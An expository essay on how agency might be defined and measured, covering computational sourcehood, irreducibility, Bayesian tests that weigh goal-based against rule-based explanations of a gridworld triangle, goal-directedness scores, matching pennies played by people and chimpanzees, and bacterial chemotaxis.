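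For Krumm and Müller, the important question is whether the computer had to represent John's thoughts and feelings to get the answer. If it predicted the omelette by some unrelated method, John has reason to doubt that his memory of his wife was the source of his decision. But suppose every successful prediction has to include something that corresponds to that memory, a property they call *computational sourcehood*. If John is also the pattern of his thoughts rather than the matter in his flat, then the safe contained a second John, and the decision came from John either way.

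The formal version uses Turing machines, which are idealised computers. A universal machine U can reproduce the output of any machine T if it receives a description of T along with T's input x. Write C_T(x, t) for the complete configuration of T after t steps, and C_U(t′) for that of U after t′ steps. U simulates T step by step if some simple function φ recovers every configuration of T, in order, from the configurations of U:

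C_T(x, t) = φ(C_U(t′)), for some later t′ at each new t.

Universal machines in textbooks reproduce the output of another machine, T, by simulating it. Krumm and Müller conjecture that every universal machine U must do this for most T, but they have not been able to prove it. The most natural version of the conjecture, that U must simulate *every* T, is false. For example, T might slowly compute an enormous prime number and then stop without printing anything. An engineer can alter U to recognise this machine from its description and stop at once, which gives the right output without any simulation. Krumm and Müller therefore restrict the conjecture to a "sufficiently diverse" set of machines, but they have yet to define that phrase.

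They also need to define "simple". If φ could be any computation, it could perform T's computation itself, and a machine that only copied its input would count as simulating everything. The lectern example raises a similar problem for the intentional stance, because an observer with enough freedom of interpretation can find almost anything in almost any object.

If Krumm and Müller are right, sourcehood would be a typical property of computations, and a program that forecasts tides would probably have it, just as John does. Krumm and Müller want to show that something already recognised as an agent can be the source of its actions in a deterministic world, so this is not an objection to their project. *Free Agency and Determinism* (Krumm and Müller, 2023) puts the question in terms of free agency rather than free will, but it still does not offer a test for telling agents from other processes.

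*Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026) argues that a person is not shown to be the source of an action just because predicting it takes a lot of computation. The action may still be determined, however much computation is needed to work it out. If a manipulator had created someone's character and ways of deliberating, that person might still be rational and responsive to reasons, and would be as hard to predict as anyone else. Many people would still doubt that the decisions were fully the person's own. The paper also claims a conditional proof about P and NP, an open problem in computer science. That claim deserves caution, but the objection does not depend on it. The philosopher Christian List would give up the link between unpredictability and agency altogether, since he holds that freedom does not need unpredictability.

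### Autonomy and undecidable questions

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, makes the most ambitious claim for unpredictability, that it is part of what makes a system autonomous. A system is autonomous under Azadi's definition if it meets three conditions:

1. It has internal states that do not depend only on its present input.
2. Some of its actions come from its own internal logic rather than entirely from outside stimuli.
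3. It can both sense and change its environment.

Azadi argues that an autonomous agent that can achieve arbitrary goals must be able to carry out any computation, using its environment as a memory tape. Azadi then uses Alan Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable, which means that no single method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. If the agent can imitate any program, no method can determine, for every starting state, whether the agent will ever reach a particular condition. From this, Azadi infers that some of the agent's behaviour must be computationally irreducible.

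The first step does not follow from the three conditions. A robot that alternates between turning left and right at successive walls seems to satisfy the definition. It remembers its last turn, uses that memory to choose the next one, and senses and moves around in its surroundings. Yet anyone can predict its behaviour indefinitely. The extra assumption about arbitrary goals excludes the robot, but one such goal is to imitate a universal computer, so the assumption already contains most of the conclusion.

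The assumption may exclude people too. Azadi states in a lemma that outside algorithms can decide every question about the behaviour of a machine with limited memory. If brains are computers, a person with a finite brain and a finite supply of paper is such a machine. Azadi acknowledges that the model often assumes unlimited resources and that real systems lack them.

Undecidability is also weaker than everyday unpredictability. It concerns whether a system will *ever* do something, over unlimited time and across infinitely many possible starting states. An observer can still predict what a deterministic agent will do in the next hour by simulating it, given enough computing power. Some questions about Rule 110 are also undecidable, because it can carry out any computation. So even if every autonomous system were undecidable, Azadi could not use undecidability to draw the "principled distinction"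 between autonomous systems and others.

Azadi's definition of irreducibility also contains a mathematical error. It uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and requires the complexity of a process's output, given its input, to be at least about as large as the number of steps the process takes. No deterministic process can satisfy this for long runs. To produce the billionth row of Rule 110 from the first, a program needs only the rule, which takes 8 bits, the number one billion, which takes 30, and a fixed set of instructions for applying the rule. The program is very short even though the run takes a billion steps. Irreducibility concerns how long a prediction takes, which Kolmogorov complexity does not measure. The same mistake undermines Azadi's claim that a deterministic but irreducible system keeps generating new information at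 a steady rate.

### The perfect optimiser

Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, compares Azadi's requirement that an agent be unpredictable with the common idea that an agent is something that optimises. The two conflict in the case of an ideal optimiser. It always does what is best for its goal, so an observer can predict it, and by Azadi's requirement it is not an agent.

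On the unpredictability account, a child who gets much better at pursuing her goal in noughts and crosses can become less of an agent. When she has just learned the rules, she faces an opponent with two in a row, and five squares are empty. She might play in any of them, so a forecaster who treats them as equally likely has a log loss of ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats. A year later she blocks the row every time, and a forecaster who expects this has a loss close to zero.

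The dilemma applies only to observers who can work out the best action for themselves. In chess or Go, a weak player watching a perfect one can predict the result but not the moves. A commenter on the LessWrong post similarly said that AlphaGo seems intelligent even to its programmers when they play against it. So the perfect optimiser would remain an agent for most human spectators. It would stop being one for an observer as strong as itself, which is odd because that observer is the best judge of its play.

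Kapelko tries to avoid this problem by defining an agent as a "continuous representation" of its accumulated experience. To predict it, an observer would need a record of everything that has happened to it as well as the formula it optimises. The observer now lacks the agent's history rather than its rule, but many things without purposes also depend on unrecorded history. A river's course in the next flood, for example, depends on centuries of earlier floods. The definition also doesn't help with the child, who will block the row whatever her earlier games were like.

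An observer can predict that block without knowing anything about the child's brain, because the child wants to avoid losing and can see the threat. Newcomb's problem does not specify how Omega makes its predictions. If Omega also predicts people from what they want and believe, its perfect record is strong evidence on Dennett's account that people are agents. On the unpredictability account, the same record is proof that people are not agents to Omega.

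## A Bayesian test of agent against device

An observer could explain the child's move at noughts and crosses by a wish to avoid losing, or by a rule of playing in the third square whenever the opponent has two in a row and that square is empty. Both descriptions predict the same move, so the success of one is not evidence against the other. Orseau and colleagues use probabilities to compare such descriptions. They build one forecaster from rules and another from goals, apply both to the same system step by step, and convert the two scores into a probability that the system is an agent.

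### A mixture of devices and a mixture of agents

At each step the system receives an input and returns an output, and the observer records both. A device model d gives a probability to every possible next output, based on the record so far. The observer does not know which device model is right, and so gives each one a weight w_d before seeing any behaviour. The weights add up to 1. The *device mixture* is the weighted average of all the forecasts:

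M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x), summed over all device models d.

Here x stands for the whole sequence of inputs, y for the whole sequence of outputs, and d(y | x) for the probability that model d assigns to those outputs. The average predicts better as the record grows. For example, suppose there are only two models, each with weight ½. If one gave the first output a probability of 0.9 and the other gave it 0.1, Bayes' rule changes their weights to 0.9 and 0.1, so the next forecast depends mostly on the model that predicted the first output better.

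The *agent mixture* has the same form, but the sum runs over goals:

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x), summed over all utility functions u.

A utility function u represents a goal by scoring each situation between 0 and 1. The goal's weight is w_u, and π_u is the forecast for a system that pursues it. To work out π_u, the observer adds up the expected present and future utility of each available action, discounting future utility and assuming that the system goes on to act well. The actions with the highest total are the best ones for that goal.

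This reverses the usual procedure in reinforcement learning, where designers specify a reward and a program learns behaviour that earns it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defines *inverse reinforcement learning* as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Orseau and colleagues use a Bayesian version to find both which goal fits best and how probable it is that the system has any of the goals.

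The agent in the model takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. If several actions tie for best, the model divides 1 − ε equally among them and ε among the remaining actions. If the model assumed a perfectly rational agent, a single wrong move would have probability zero and rule the goal out for good.

The observer does not know ε, so the model averages over all values from 0 to 1. With A available actions and exactly one best action at each step, a system that chose the best action in k out of T steps gets

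π_u(y | x) = 1/(T + 1) · 1/C(T, k) · 1/(A − 1)^(T − k).

The factor 1/(T + 1) gives equal probability to each possible number of best actions, from 0 to T, because that number isn't known in advance. C(T, k) is the number of ways to place k best actions among T steps, and the last factor covers the choice among wrong actions at each of the other steps. With four actions, 20 best actions out of 20 have a probability of 1/21, or a log loss of 3.04 nats. One mistake lowers the probability to 1/1,260 and raises the loss to 7.14 nats. Guessing evenly among the four actions would give a loss of 27.7 nats, so the goal still predicts the system very well.

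Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures a prior probability of ½ each. Bayes' rule then yields

P(agent | y, x) = M_g(y | x) / (M_d(y | x) + M_g(y | x)).

The denominator covers every explanation the observer allows, and the numerator covers only those based on goals. The odds in favour of an agent are M_g / M_d, which equals e^(L_d − L_g), where L_d and L_g are the log losses of the device and agent mixtures.

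### Four balloons in a maze

The test system is a triangle that can move up, down, left or right in a simulated grid with walls. The grid has four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) at fixed positions. Each balloon is a possible goal, and all four have equal weight. The agent models include a full map of the maze, so they give the best move towards each balloon from any cell.

The devices use much less information. They respond only to their last action and to the next cell in that direction, which may be a wall, be empty or hold a balloon of one of the four colours. That makes 24 situations. A fixed rule assigns one of four actions to each, so there are 4²⁴ such rules, or about 280 trillion. The device mixture also allows for errors. If the system has been in a situation n times and took a certain action m of those times, the mixture gives a probability of (m + 1)/(n + 4) that it will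 take that action the next time.

For a system that circles a block of four empty cells, turning at every step, this probability rises with each lap, from 1/4 to 2/5 to 3/6 and so on. The total log loss over six laps is about 17.7 nats, compared with 33.3 for uniform guessing. Orseau and colleagues report a similar figure, 18.01 nats, for their own 25-step circular path. The table gives their log losses in nats and the resulting odds.

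| Path | Device loss | Agent loss | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | About 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 944 to 1 for an agent |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Change of goal on the way, switching model | 64.49 | 30.30 | About 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
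| The same path, no switching model | 64.49 | 92.14 | About 1 trillion to 1 for a device |

On the straight path the gap is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85 nats. Since e^6.85 is about 944, the odds of an agent are about 944 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. Describing the path in terms of goals saves about 10 bits, as in Dennett's compression test, but here the comparison is with a good rule instead of a bit map.

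The agent mixture predicts the circling path worse than uniform guessing, which would have a log loss of 34.7 nats over 25 steps. Its uncertainty about the goal and the error rate adds to its loss, and assuming any of the four goals barely improves its predictions.

The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. At least 15 of the moves must have led away from the balloon or into a wall, yet the odds for an agent are about a hundred times higher than on the straight path. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours. The device mixture also does poorly on the slow route, and a small advantage per step can add up over a long record. The odds therefore measure how much evidence there is for a goal, so they can be higher for a system that takes detours than for one that moves efficiently.

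### Changing goals halfway

In the last two rows of the table, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. Under an agent model with a single fixed goal, much of this path counts as mistakes. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had observed that people often change goals midway, so Orseau and colleagues added a model in which agents can do the same.

In this model the agent changes its goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), so changes become rarer over time. For a system that never changes its goal, the extra loss is at most ln(t + 1), or 4.6 nats after 100 steps. A change at step 20 adds about 4.4 nats to the loss, because both its timing and the new goal are uncertain. Without this penalty, an observer could explain any path by assuming a new goal at every step.

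The switching model lowers the agent loss on this path from 92.14 to 30.30 nats. While the triangle is heading for the green balloon, several goals fit its moves equally well, and green becomes clearly the most probable goal only after the triangle passes the entrance to the middle corridor. The mixture can favour an agent before that point because all the goals that predict a move contribute to M_g. Similarly, Dennett's two observers of Ella could agree that she was an agent without agreeing on what she wanted.

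The triangle made the same moves in both rows. The odds went from a trillion to one in favor of a device to 700 trillion to one in favor of an agent because the observer had thought of a new kind of agent.

### Goals and errors that the observer supplies

Orseau and colleagues chose the four goals by hand, but their general framework allows any utility function, including ones that depend on the whole history. This seems to allow empty goals. Abel and colleagues point to a classic result of inverse reinforcement learning, that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behavior, since no action is better than any other. The Bayesian test handles this case because, if all four actions are equally good, the agent model must divide its probability among them. Its loss is then at least ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats per step, which is no better than guessing at random.

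Goals tailored to a system's behavior pose a more serious problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, construct a reward function for any given policy by assigning 1 to the action that the policy prescribes and 0 to every other action. A system with that policy is perfectly rational relative to this reward function, because it always takes the rewarded action.

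Suppose an observer adds "keep circling" as a fifth goal, with the same weight as each of the four balloons. If the circling triangle makes the best move for this goal at each of its 25 steps, the agent loss falls from 37.48 to about 4.9 nats. The odds change from 290 million to one in favour of a device to about half a million to one in favour of an agent. Another observer could make a device more probable again by adding "turn at every step" to the devices as a single rule with a large weight of its own. Both additions describe the same circles, and the triangle's behaviour doesn't favour either one.

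Another choice is how to model mistakes. With a fixed ε, the agent errs at random and all wrong actions are equally likely. People tend to err systematically, and Armstrong and Mindermann warn that such errors distort inferences that assume random noise. A driver who always takes the same needlessly long road home would seem to make a new random error at every junction, even though he plainly wants to get home. False beliefs cause a similar problem. The general framework allows for agents that are unsure about their surroundings and learn about them, but in the gridworld every agent knows the maze, so a triangle with a wrong map would look incompetent.

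MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use a different model of error. Among all the policies that achieve a given average utility, they pick the most random one, which assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. For a single choice, this makes the probability of an action proportional to

exp(β · expected utility of the action),

where β measures how rational the system is. Costly mistakes are then rarer than cheap ones, which is more realistic than a fixed ε. In their example, a mouse has to go left or right to reach a piece of cheese, and goes the right way 80% of the time. The best-fitting model has an average log loss of 0.50 nats, while guessing costs 0.69. The difference of 0.19 is the mouse's score for goal-directedness, and a mouse that never errs scores 0.69.

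This method needs no device mixture, because the alternative is always a uniform guess. That avoids arguments about which devices to include, but the method no longer compares agent with device, as the test was meant to do. A clockwork mouse that turns towards the smell of cheese also scores 0.69, however simple its rule is.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, though they note that an observer could give the score a negative sign instead. The gridworld test has a milder form of the same feature. Its error rate can be as high as 1, so a triangle that never makes a best move towards the blue balloon can also provide some evidence for an agent with that goal.

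### A prior over all programs

An observer who distrusts hand-picked lists could include every computable device and give simpler ones more weight. Orseau and colleagues suggest a weight of 2^(−ℓ) for a device with a description of ℓ bits, so each additional bit halves the weight. This is a version of the *Solomonoff prior*. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) defines this prior using a universal computer that receives coin flips as its program. The prior probability of a string is the chance that the computer's output begins with that string.

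If a device with a description of ℓ bits predicts the system, then under this prior the mixture's total prediction loss exceeds the device's by at most ℓ · ln 2 nats, however long the record is. For a 100-bit device, the bound is about 69 nats.

But a list of all computable devices includes the agents. A programmer can write an *interpreter*, a program that reads the description of a goal, works out the best action and prints it. Let c be the length of the interpreter in bits, including a map of the maze. Followed by the ℓ-bit description of a goal, it forms a device of c + ℓ bits that behaves exactly as the agent would. The device mixture thus contains a copy of every agent, with a weight smaller by a factor of 2^c. It follows that

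M_d ≥ 2^(−c) · M_g, and therefore M_g / M_d ≤ 2^c.

The odds for an agent can never exceed 2^c to 1, where c is the length in bits of the interpreter, the program that does the planning. A 10-bit interpreter would limit the odds to 1,024 to 1, even for a system that had pursued its goal without error for a century. A real interpreter would be much longer, so the odds could still be very high. In the long run, though, confidence would depend on the interpreter's length and not on anything further that the system did.

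Orseau and colleagues also allow a Solomonoff prior over goals, which limits the odds in favor of a deterministic device too. A short program can convert any such device into an agent with Armstrong and Mindermann's tailor-made reward, so the agent's goal is only slightly more complex than the device. The limit grows slowly to allow for the unknown error rate.

Observers with different priors normally come to agree as evidence accumulates. The Solomonoff prior guarantees this for predictions, because a fixed number of bits matters less as the record grows. The guarantee does not extend to the choice between agent and device, where each side can copy the other and the fixed number of bits may be all that separates them. That number depends on the programming language the observer uses to measure length. Armstrong and Mindermann note that changing the language alters all such lengths by at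 most a constant, but that the constant can be arbitrarily large.

### Charging for computing time

The interpreter carries only a small penalty because the Solomonoff prior ignores how long a program runs. A *speed prior* also penalizes running time. In the version by Filan and colleagues, a program of ℓ bits that needs t steps to produce the data has a weight of 2^(−ℓ)/t, so doubling the running time reduces the weight as much as adding one bit. A device that copies an agent has to plan its moves, and a million steps of planning carry the same penalty as about 20 additional bits. The penalty for the copy also grows slowly as the record gets longer.

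Orseau and colleagues recognise that this creates the opposite danger, that everything may look like an agent. Their agent models use the best action at each step, with no penalty for the computation needed to find it. If every device behaves like an agent with some goal, then any device that takes long to compute is penalised less when described as an agent. As a possible correction, they lower the weight of each goal from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ). For a goal of 10 bits, the weight drops from about one in a thousand to about one in a million. That extra factor of about a thousand would turn odds of 944 to 1 for an agent into a slight preference for a device.

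Orseau and colleagues do not derive the factor of 2. It also penalises complicated goals whether or not they are contrived, and a person's goals are surely complicated. Penalising agents for planning by the same rule as devices would seem fairer, but this too would describe only one kind of observer. Nozick's Martians, who can calculate anything effortlessly, have something like a Solomonoff prior. A human who can tell at a glance what another person wants needs almost no calculation to account for the planning. Orseau and colleagues agree that the answer depends on how efficiently an observer can apply each kind of explanation, and suggest a prior could reflect the observer's computing limits and background knowledge.

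### Agency or the cheaper description

The test's results make sense only as comparisons between two descriptions of a path. In the gridworld, the experimenter makes the triangle follow a chosen sequence of moves, so a person with a purpose was behind both the circles and the trip to the magenta balloon. If the test were meant to detect what produced the moves, "device" would be the wrong verdict on the circles. Treating the triangle as the system in question, instead of the person, does not solve this, because the triangle was not an agent on its way to the balloon either. The comparison also has to favour one of the two descriptions even when both are bad, as they are for a path of random moves.

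Orseau and colleagues subtitle their paper "A Relative Definition of Agency" and hold that every physical system can be described as an agent or as a device. They use the posterior probability to measure how much sense each description makes to a particular observer, given that observer's biases and knowledge. They leave it to later work to find out how well the results match human judgements.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of this kind can be objective, because it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One reason it gives is that goals have no natural level of detail. A tennis player may want to win the match, win by a certain margin, or win within a certain time, and the same strokes can fit all three goals. The agent mixture can add up the contributions of such goals without choosing between them. But someone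 still has to choose which goals to include and how to weight them, and the example of the circling triangle shows how much can depend on those choices.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes replacing the comparison of predictions with a check on the system's physical workings. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of its surroundings and must rely on beliefs about it. A system passes the check if its workings are consistent with having such beliefs, updating them rationally and acting on them in the best way for some goal. This would at least distinguish a triangle that someone pushes around from a robot that keeps track of where it is. But the check requires access to the mechanism, which Dennett's account was supposed to do without. An ordinary agent that makes mistakes would also fail it, though the paper does not claim that all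 agents are rational.

The answer is relative to the observer, but it is not entirely arbitrary, because some observers predict better than others. An observer without the switching model calls the goal-changing triangle a device, and the best loss available to that observer is 64.49 nats, compared with 30.30 for one who has the model. The first observer has missed a pattern, much as Dennett says the Martians do. For the circling triangle, "keep circling" and "turn at every step" predict the moves about equally well once both are on the lists. Two observers who weight these descriptions differently can then disagree about whether the triangle is an agent without either of them predicting its next move any worse.

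## Telling an agent from a random process

Orseau and colleagues also tested a triangle that made 100 random moves, each equally likely to be up, down, left or right. The device mixture, their weighted average of rule-based forecasters, had a log loss of 141.64 nats on this path, and the agent mixture, which averages goal-based forecasters, had 144.11. The gap of 2.47 nats gives odds of about 12 to 1 in favor of a device, or a probability of 0.92, so the test classified the triangle as a device.

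"Device" is a reasonable label for a die, since a die has no goals and a device's rule may involve chance. But a probability of 0.92 wrongly suggests that the observer found a rule in the moves. Orseau and colleagues point out that both losses are high because random behaviour is hard to explain as either an agent's or a device's, but their test had no third option.

### A die as the third hypothesis

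A fair four-sided die gives every move a probability of 1/4. Orseau and colleagues do not include this hypothesis or calculate its loss, but the arithmetic is short:

100 · ln 4 ≈ 138.6 nats.

The die therefore predicts the path better than either mixture. The table shows the results when the observer gives all three hypotheses the same prior probability.

| Hypothesis | Log loss (nats) | Probability without the die | Probability with the die |
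|---|---|---|---|
| Device mixture | 141.64 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Agent mixture | 144.11 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| Fair four-sided die | 138.63 | – | 0.95 |

The die's probability may be higher, because the published counts of the triangle's moves add up to 99, not 100, and the device loss of 141.64 matches those 99 moves exactly. On 99 moves the die's loss is 137.2 nats, and its probability rises to about 0.99. Even with the less favourable figure for 100 moves, an observer who initially gave the die one chance in ten and split the rest between the mixtures would end up at about 0.8.

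The device mixture does worse than the die because it has to learn a separate set of probabilities for each situation, and a random path has nothing to learn. It can still do better in some situations by chance. All four times the triangle had just tried to move up and faced a wall, it went right, and on those moves the device mixture has a loss of 3.6 nats against the die's 5.5. Four random moves are all the same about once in 64 times, so chance can produce what looks like a rule for turning at walls. The mixture loses more by fitting separate probabilities in the other situations than it gains in this one.

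Even the preference for a device over an agent depended on a detail of the maze. Where only one of the four moves is best, an agent with an error rate of 3/4 chooses each move with probability 1/4, so it behaves exactly like a die. Where two moves tie for best, the error rate that does this is 1/2. No single rate fits both kinds of cell, and the best fit that Orseau and colleagues report, about 0.6, lies between them. If exactly one move had been best at every step, the agent loss over 100 steps could not have exceeded

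ln 101 + ln C(100, 25) + 75 · ln 3 ≈ 140.9 nats,

whatever the triangle did. That is below 141.64, so with the same device loss the test would have leaned towards "agent" on a path of pure chance.

Adding the die fixes this case only because the observer knows the odds in advance. An observer who suspects a loaded die but has to estimate its four probabilities from the 99 recorded moves has a loss of about 141.2 nats, hardly lower than the device mixture's.

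### Scoring against a uniform guess

MacDermott and colleagues' score, *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*, measures how much better a goal-based model predicts a system's behavior than a uniform guess does, the kind of guess that suits a fair die. The observer sets the model's level of rationality, β, to the value that predicts best. At β = 0 the model is itself a uniform guess, so the score can never fall below zero.

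Suppose that an animal can press one of two levers and only one of them delivers food. If it presses the food lever with probability p, the best-fitting model also gives that lever probability p, and the score is

ln 2 + p · ln p + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p).

An animal that presses the food lever half the time scores 0 nats, one that presses it nine times in ten scores about 0.37, and one that always presses it scores ln 2, or about 0.69. Scores add up across decisions, so the highest possible score for 100 moves with four options each is 138.6 nats, the same as the die's loss on the random path.

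MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small gridworld with a cliff along one edge. They took a policy that was optimal for reaching a goal square and replaced between 10% and 90% of its choices with random ones. The score fell towards zero as the policy became more random. It also fell with increasing randomness when a program searched for the goal that best fitted the policy, so the search did not find a spurious goal in the random choices.

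A second experiment used only optimal policies and enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for reaching the goal fell as the goal got easier, because more policies would have reached it anyway. An agent that perfectly pursues an easy goal can therefore look more like a random process than one that perfectly pursues a hard goal.

A fair coin's true score is zero, but its estimated score from a finite record can be higher. If it lands heads seven times out of ten, a model with the goal "heads" scores 0.08 nats per toss. The estimate is never negative, and it is positive whenever the numbers of heads and tails differ, so on average it exceeds the true score. It is therefore biased for a coin, although MacDermott and colleagues call the estimate from recorded behaviour unbiased. The average error is about 1/(2n) nats per toss for n tosses, which is negligible after a thousand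 tosses but not after ten.

Loaded coins are a bigger problem, because the measure compares goals with a uniform guess and most random processes are not uniform. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and heads turns on a lamp, the coin scores 0.37 for the goal of lighting the lamp, the same as the animal at the levers. An observer can still tell the animal from the coin by moving the food between the levers at random. The animal's presses will follow the food, while a coin loaded towards the left lever will select the lever with food only half the time and score zero.

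### Which goals to try

To calculate a score, the observer must first choose what the goal might be about. Suppose a mouse always turns left while an experimenter puts cheese on the left or right at random. The mouse gets the cheese half the time, so its score for cheese is 0. If the observer also considers goals about where the mouse ends up, the mouse's score is 0.69, because the observer can predict every move from the goal "be on the left". A mouse that turns left or right at random scores 0 for both kinds of goal, so an observer who considered only cheese could not tell the two mice apart.

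Allowing too wide a range of goals is just as unhelpful. If goals can concern the system's own actions, Armstrong and Mindermann's tailor-made reward gives every deterministic policy the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving actions out of the goal and counting only their effects, such as the mouse's position. They suggest treating the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides for goal-directedness, so a low score may only mean that the observer chose the wrong variables.

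The goal of valuing all outcomes equally fits a die, because it is consistent with any behaviour. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) models agents with randomly generated goals and gives this goal a probability of zero, because a system that is indifferent between all outcomes has, in effect, no final goals. The agents in that model choose at random between equally good options, so an agent indifferent between all outcomes would behave like a die in every choice.

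Like the Bayesian test, the goal-directedness measure needs no special rule to exclude indifference, because its model of an indifferent agent is a uniform guess, which scores zero. Dice and indifferent agents therefore both score zero, which seems right because neither has a purpose. But an agent with strong preferences can also score zero.

### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal the coins at the same time. The matching player wins if the coins show the same face, and the mismatching player wins if they differ. The winner gains one point and the loser loses one.

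In matching pennies, a player who notices any habit in their opponent's choices can exploit it. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies such that neither player could do better by changing only their own. The game has just one, in which both players choose heads with probability 1/2, independently each round. This is a *mixed strategy*, meaning that the player deliberately chooses at random.

A person who plays this way wants to win and has a good reason for every part of the policy, but their choices have the same probabilities as the flips of a fair coin. The goal-directedness score is therefore 0 for every goal an observer might try, and the best log loss is 0.69 nats per round. Real people usually switch between heads and tails too often when they try to be random, so a patient observer can often tell a human player from a coin. This becomes harder as the player gets better at randomizing.

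The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that players who never randomise can appear to be playing a mixed strategy. Each player has small private reasons for preferring one option in a given round, and acts on them. Others don't know these reasons, so the choices look random to them.

### Changing what the opponent can win

The player and the coin come apart when the stakes change. Suppose that the mismatching player now gains 3 points instead of 1 for winning with heads, while all the other payoffs stay the same. Let p be the probability that the matching player shows heads. On average, the mismatching player gets

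3(1 − p) − p = 3 − 4p from showing heads, and

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 from showing tails.

If one option had a higher expected payoff, the mismatching player would always choose it and become predictable. The two payoffs must therefore be equal in equilibrium, which gives p = 2/3. The matching player now shows heads two-thirds of the time to guard against the opponent's more valuable win, whereas a coin in that player's place would still land heads half the time.

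The change is small, so detecting it takes many rounds. A forecaster who expects heads with probability 2/3 loses 0.637 nats per round on average, while one who expects a fair coin loses 0.693. At a gain of 0.057 nats per round, reaching odds of 20 to 1 against a fair coin takes about 53 rounds on average.

An observer must also change the opponent's payoffs, because the matching player's equilibrium strategy depends only on what the opponent can win. If the observer tripled the matching player's own prize for winning with heads, a perfect equilibrium player would keep showing heads half the time and would still look like a coin.

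Most formal models of goal pursuit would not predict the shift to 2/3. In equilibrium, heads and tails are equally good for the matching player, given what the opponent does. The agent model that Orseau and colleagues use divides its probability equally between tied actions, so it would predict 1/2 both before and after the change. The observer has to model two agents at once to derive 2/3. This gives some support to Rajcic and Søgaard's recommendation to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in systems of several agents.

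### Chimpanzees and people at the same game

In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014) had pairs of chimpanzees play three versions of the game for food by pressing a left or right button on a touch panel. Only the matching player's payoffs changed between versions, so in theory only the mismatching player's choices should have changed. At equilibrium, the mismatching player would press the right button 50%, 75% and 80% of the time. The mismatching chimpanzees pressed it 50%, 73% and 79% of the time, and the matching chimpanzees stayed close to 50%.

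In the first version, an observer who saw only how often the animals chose each button might have mistaken their choices for coin flips. The other two versions rule that out, at least for the mismatching players. The experimenters did not tell the players what their opponents could win, so the chimpanzees must have picked up the difference from how their opponents played. Martin and colleagues found that a player's choices depended on the opponent's earlier choices, more strongly in chimpanzees than in people. This evidence is weaker because the analysis left out the quarter of chimpanzee sessions in which an animal strongly favored one side.

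People are often much further from equilibrium. *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* (Leng, Lian and colleagues, 2023) describes an American experiment by Goeree and Holt in which 50 people played matching pennies once. When the payoffs were symmetric, their choices split about evenly. When one option could win players in one role an especially large prize, 96% of them chose it, although the equilibrium was still 50%. When the experimenters moved the large prize to the other option, 92% chose that.

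These players were poor game theorists, but their choices were clearly not random. In the lopsided games, a simple goal model in which people go for the biggest prize predicts their choices far better than equilibrium theory does. A test for agency should therefore check whether choices depend on the payoffs rather than whether they are correct.

Leng and colleagues repeated these games in Beijing over 50 rounds. With the large prize on offer, players in the same role stayed within about three percentage points of an even split. Going by those frequencies alone, the Beijing players would have been harder to tell from coins than the American players were, though nobody would conclude that they had less of a purpose. Their opponents were easier to distinguish from a random process. Equilibrium play required them to choose one option 87.5% of the time, but in one session they chose it 71% of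 the time, and that share rose by about a quarter of a percentage point per round.

### Bacteria that tumble

Randomness can also be useful when there is no opponent. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in nearly straight *runs* of about a second, separated by *tumbles* of about a tenth of a second. After each tumble, it sets off in a more or less random direction. *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Berg, 1988) explains why it does not steer towards food. The cell is so small and moves so fast that it can't usefully compare the concentrations at its two ends, and collisions with water molecules turn it off course within about ten seconds. Instead, it compares the concentration of an attractive chemical over the past second with that over the three seconds before, and tends to keep running for longer if the concentration is rising.

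The individual turns remain hard to predict. *High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope* reports that, across 2,551 bacteria, run lengths roughly followed an exponential distribution. With such a distribution, knowing how long a run has lasted does not help an observer predict how much longer it will continue. The turns averaged 57°, so they were not completely random. If every new direction were equally likely, the average would be 90°.

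The longer runs nevertheless produce a net drift. Grognot and Taute (2021), in *A multiscale 3D chemotaxis assay reveals bacterial navigation mechanisms*, tracked thousands of *E. coli* cells in a chemical gradient. The cells swam at about 30 micrometres per second and drifted towards the attractant at 2.7 micrometres per second, about 9% of their swimming speed.

An observer with one short track would almost certainly miss this. Grognot and Taute's formula puts the statistical error at about 12% of the drift for 3,000 tracks, but at more than six times the drift for a single track. *Biased reorientation in the chemotaxis of peritrichous bacteria Salmonella enterica serovar Typhimurium* shows the problem in real cells of a related species. Earlier studies that pooled many bacteria had found that runs towards the attractant were about 1.5 times as long as runs away from it. When 23 cells were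 tracked one at a time, some showed no difference.

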